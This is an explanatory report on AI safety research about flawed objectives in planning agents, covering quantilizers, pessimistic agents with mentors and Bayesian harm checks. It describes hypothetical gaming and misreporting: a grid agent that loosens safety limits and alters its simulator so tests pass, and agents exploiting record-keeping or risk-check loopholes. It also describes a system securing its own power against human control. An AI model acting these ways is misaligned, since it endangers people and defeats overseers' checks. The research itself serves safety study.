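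One example is an agent that runs the software of an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, which puts the grid at risk of a major blackout. It then alters the simulator so that the safety tests still pass.

They prove that avoiding catastrophe on average requires the stand-in to contain at least this much information about the true goal:

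$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar v\big)$$

Here $\bar v$ is slightly above the average value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and $D$ is the KL divergence between two coin flips with heads probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\bar v$. The attainability $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one specific outcome. Attainability matters because a safe outcome may be impossible, so the stand-in has to rate many alternatives correctly.

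With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\bar v = 0.01$, $D$ is 2.3 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the stand-in needs about 0.3 megabytes of information, which is easy to supply. At one in a trillion, it needs about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger figures for a real coding agent, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes, but they did not measure these figures.

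The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about whether the next one is. Reward models, however, are meant to generalise between similar cases. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. The paper argues that the requirement would still be very large, although this depends on how hard it is to reach each group.

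Goldilocks' Law is a more hopeful result. Under mild conditions, even a stand-in with very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if the agent optimises it weakly enough. The proof doesn't show how to find that level of optimisation.

### The dispute over planners that maximise an evaluation

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an AI system that searches a world model for actions with a low predicted cost. Part of the cost is hard-wired, so training can't change it. This part might include something like pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure in seeing people happy. A trainable critic predicts the future cost. LeCun later described such systems as having objectives with guardrails. The guardrails are fixed costs that apply whatever task people set, and LeCun argues that this design makes the systems controllable.

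Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that some of these costs work against human control. A system that avoids hunger has a reason to secure its own power supply if people might not recharge it. LeCun has argued elsewhere that intelligence alone doesn't create a drive to dominate. But the system Byrnes describes would resist control even without such a drive, as a means to its other goals.

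Byrnes also doubts that anyone knows how to write the cost for kindness. LeCun's paper describes it only briefly, so Byrnes considers one way to build it, in which people label video for signs such as joy and praise and a network learns to predict the labels. The system might then get its best score by keeping people on a heroin drip while they thank it. Even if the network were right about ordinary scenes, the planner would favor scenes that the network overrates and plans whose cost the critic underestimates. In this report's terms, the network's mistakes are goal errors and the critic's are mostly outcome errors.

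Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists but nobody has found it. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies with changes to LeCun's architecture that might address the objections. No one in this exchange tests a working system of this kind.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, makes a broader argument against any AI design that searches for the plan some grader rates highest. Turner compares a child who wants to work hard with one who wants their mother to judge that they are working hard. Only the second child has a reason to fool the mother. Turner gives about 95% odds that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an equally intelligent planner.

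Alternatively, a system's values could influence which plans it considers without the system searching for the plan those values rate highest. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner argues that such values don't have to withstand a search for plans that exploit their errors, because the system has no reason to run one. For example, a system that wants to learn will avoid situations that only make it think it is learning.

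Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people would still have to instil those values, and could get them slightly wrong. A child who values hard courses instead of learning might keep choosing harder courses and getting worse grades. Shah added that considering only two or three plans isn't enough to be safe, because safety also depends on where those plans come from. Turner answered that small flaws in values do much less damage than flaws in a grader, because only a grader's flaws become the target of a search.

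The evidence on planners supports part of each position. In the maze experiments of Liu and colleagues, a few learned proposals beat a heavy gradient search. This fits Turner's case for not searching everything, although the experiments measured outcome error rather than goal error. In the calculated example, a limited method fell to a true reward of 0.04. This supports Shah, because a small search fails when the error lies close to ordinary behaviour. Neither result shows how to instil good values.

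### Quantilizers and their price

A quantilizer limits the damage from an unknown error in its goal by choosing at random among good plans instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came up with the idea, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it. The announcement gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash.

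The designers start with a base distribution over plans that they consider fairly safe, such as the plans people would choose. The quantilizer ranks those plans by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability, and samples a plan from what is left. No plan's probability can rise by a factor of more than $1/q$. If $P$ is the base distribution, $Q$ the quantilizer's distribution and $c(a) \ge 0$ any cost of plan $a$, then

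$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{P(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[c]$$

If one in a million base plans is disastrous and $q$ is 1%, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a disastrous plan. This bound holds for any score, however wrong, and the designers don't need to know which plans are dangerous. *Embedded Agency* notes that this lets us trust a class of actions without trusting any single action in it.

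The same arithmetic also limits the benefits. At $q = 1\%$, a brilliant plan that people would choose once in a billion times can come up at most once in 10 million. And if one in 50 choices from the base distribution is disastrous, the bound on the probability of disaster at that setting is 200%, so it doesn't limit the risk at all.

Best-of-N sampling has a similar guarantee. The cost of the chosen plan can't exceed the total cost of all $N$ samples, so its expected cost is at most $N$ times the base cost. A planner that draws 100 random plans and takes the best has the same bound as a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$. The cross-entropy method lacks this guarantee because each round draws its plans from a new distribution centred on the previous round's best plans.

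The bound also weakens if the quantilizer chooses one step at a time. With $q = 10\%$ at each of ten steps, the probability of a particular harmful sequence could rise by a factor of up to $10^{10}$. Choosing a whole ten-step plan at once would limit the factor to 10.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested the idea in a small grid world. The grid had good tiles with a true reward of 0.9 and a faulty tile that showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Q-learning got stuck on the faulty tile. The quantilising agent observed about as much reward as Q-learning but received much more true reward, though its results varied far more between runs. The agent's best setting depended on the number of good tiles, which a designer may not know.

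### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that plans for the worst plausible case and sometimes asks for help. Each of its world models predicts both observations and rewards, so its uncertainty covers what earns reward as well as what will happen. Unlike an uncertainty penalty, the method judges each plan by its result in a single bad case:

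1. Rank the world models by their probability given everything seen so far, and keep the most likely ones until they cover a share $\beta$ of the total.
2. Find the policy whose lowest expected return among those models is highest.
3. Draw a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimate what the mentor would earn.
4. Let the mentor act if that estimate exceeds the pessimistic return by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic return is zero. Otherwise follow the pessimistic policy.

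Suppose three world models have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Policy A would return 0.9, 0.2 and 0 in them, and policy B would return 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.85$, the agent considers only the first two models and chooses B, because B's worst return is 0.5 and A's is 0.2. If the mentor's estimated return is 0.8 and the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the mentor acts with probability 15%. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent also considers the third model, so B's worst return drops to 0.1 and the probability that the mentor acts rises to 35%.

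Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that, for any class of events, a high enough $\beta$ makes it very likely that the agent never causes an unprecedented event in that class. The designers don't have to list the dangerous events. The mentor can still cause an unprecedented event, and the guarantee doesn't cover repeats of harms that have already occurred.

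The proofs require the true world to be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter suggest making that plausible by including every world that a computer program could describe, but then nobody can compute the probabilities exactly. They acknowledge this tradeoff, and they haven't shown that a practical approximation would keep the guarantees. They also cite earlier experiments in which extreme worst-case learning did more harm than good.

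### Bayesian bounds on harm

Pessimism can also serve as a check on someone else's planner. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes rejecting any action whose probability of harm might be too high. The check uses the probability of harm under the most worrying theory of the world that is still plausible, rather than an average over theories, because the correct theory may be in the minority.

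Bengio and colleagues take the theory with the highest product of its probability given the data and the probability of harm it predicts. They prove that if the data are independent samples from one fixed distribution, then after enough data, that theory's estimate of harm is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

An agent's own actions change the data it sees, and a second bound covers this case. It uses a theory only if the theory's probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all likelier ones. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the highest estimate of harm among the remaining theories is never below the true value.

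$\alpha$ may need to be very small. In their experiment, an agent chose among ten slot machines that exploded if they paid out too much, and it started with 1,024 equally likely theories. A guarantee with 95% confidence would need $\alpha$ below $0.05/1{,}024$, or about 0.00005. A very low $\alpha$ made the check reject almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the check rejected few actions and the agent often died. Values in between did about as well as averaging over the theories.

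A cautious set of theories also helps with one kind of goal error. While the recording works, no amount of data can separate "harm occurred" from "the system recorded harm", because both predict the same data. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories will very likely stay in the set until the recording first fails. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the check could stop an agent from trying it.

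In practice, a neural network would have to estimate these probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues list its errors as an open problem. They ask how to ensure the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. Suppose a planner considers 10,000 plans, 1,000 of them harmful, and the check wrongly passes 1 in 100 of the harmful ones. About 10 harmful plans would pass along with some 9,000 safe ones, so a plan picked at random from those that passed would be harmful about 0.1% of the time. But if harmful plans tend to score higher, as they do for the grid agent that loosens its safety limits, the planner could pick one of those 10 every time.
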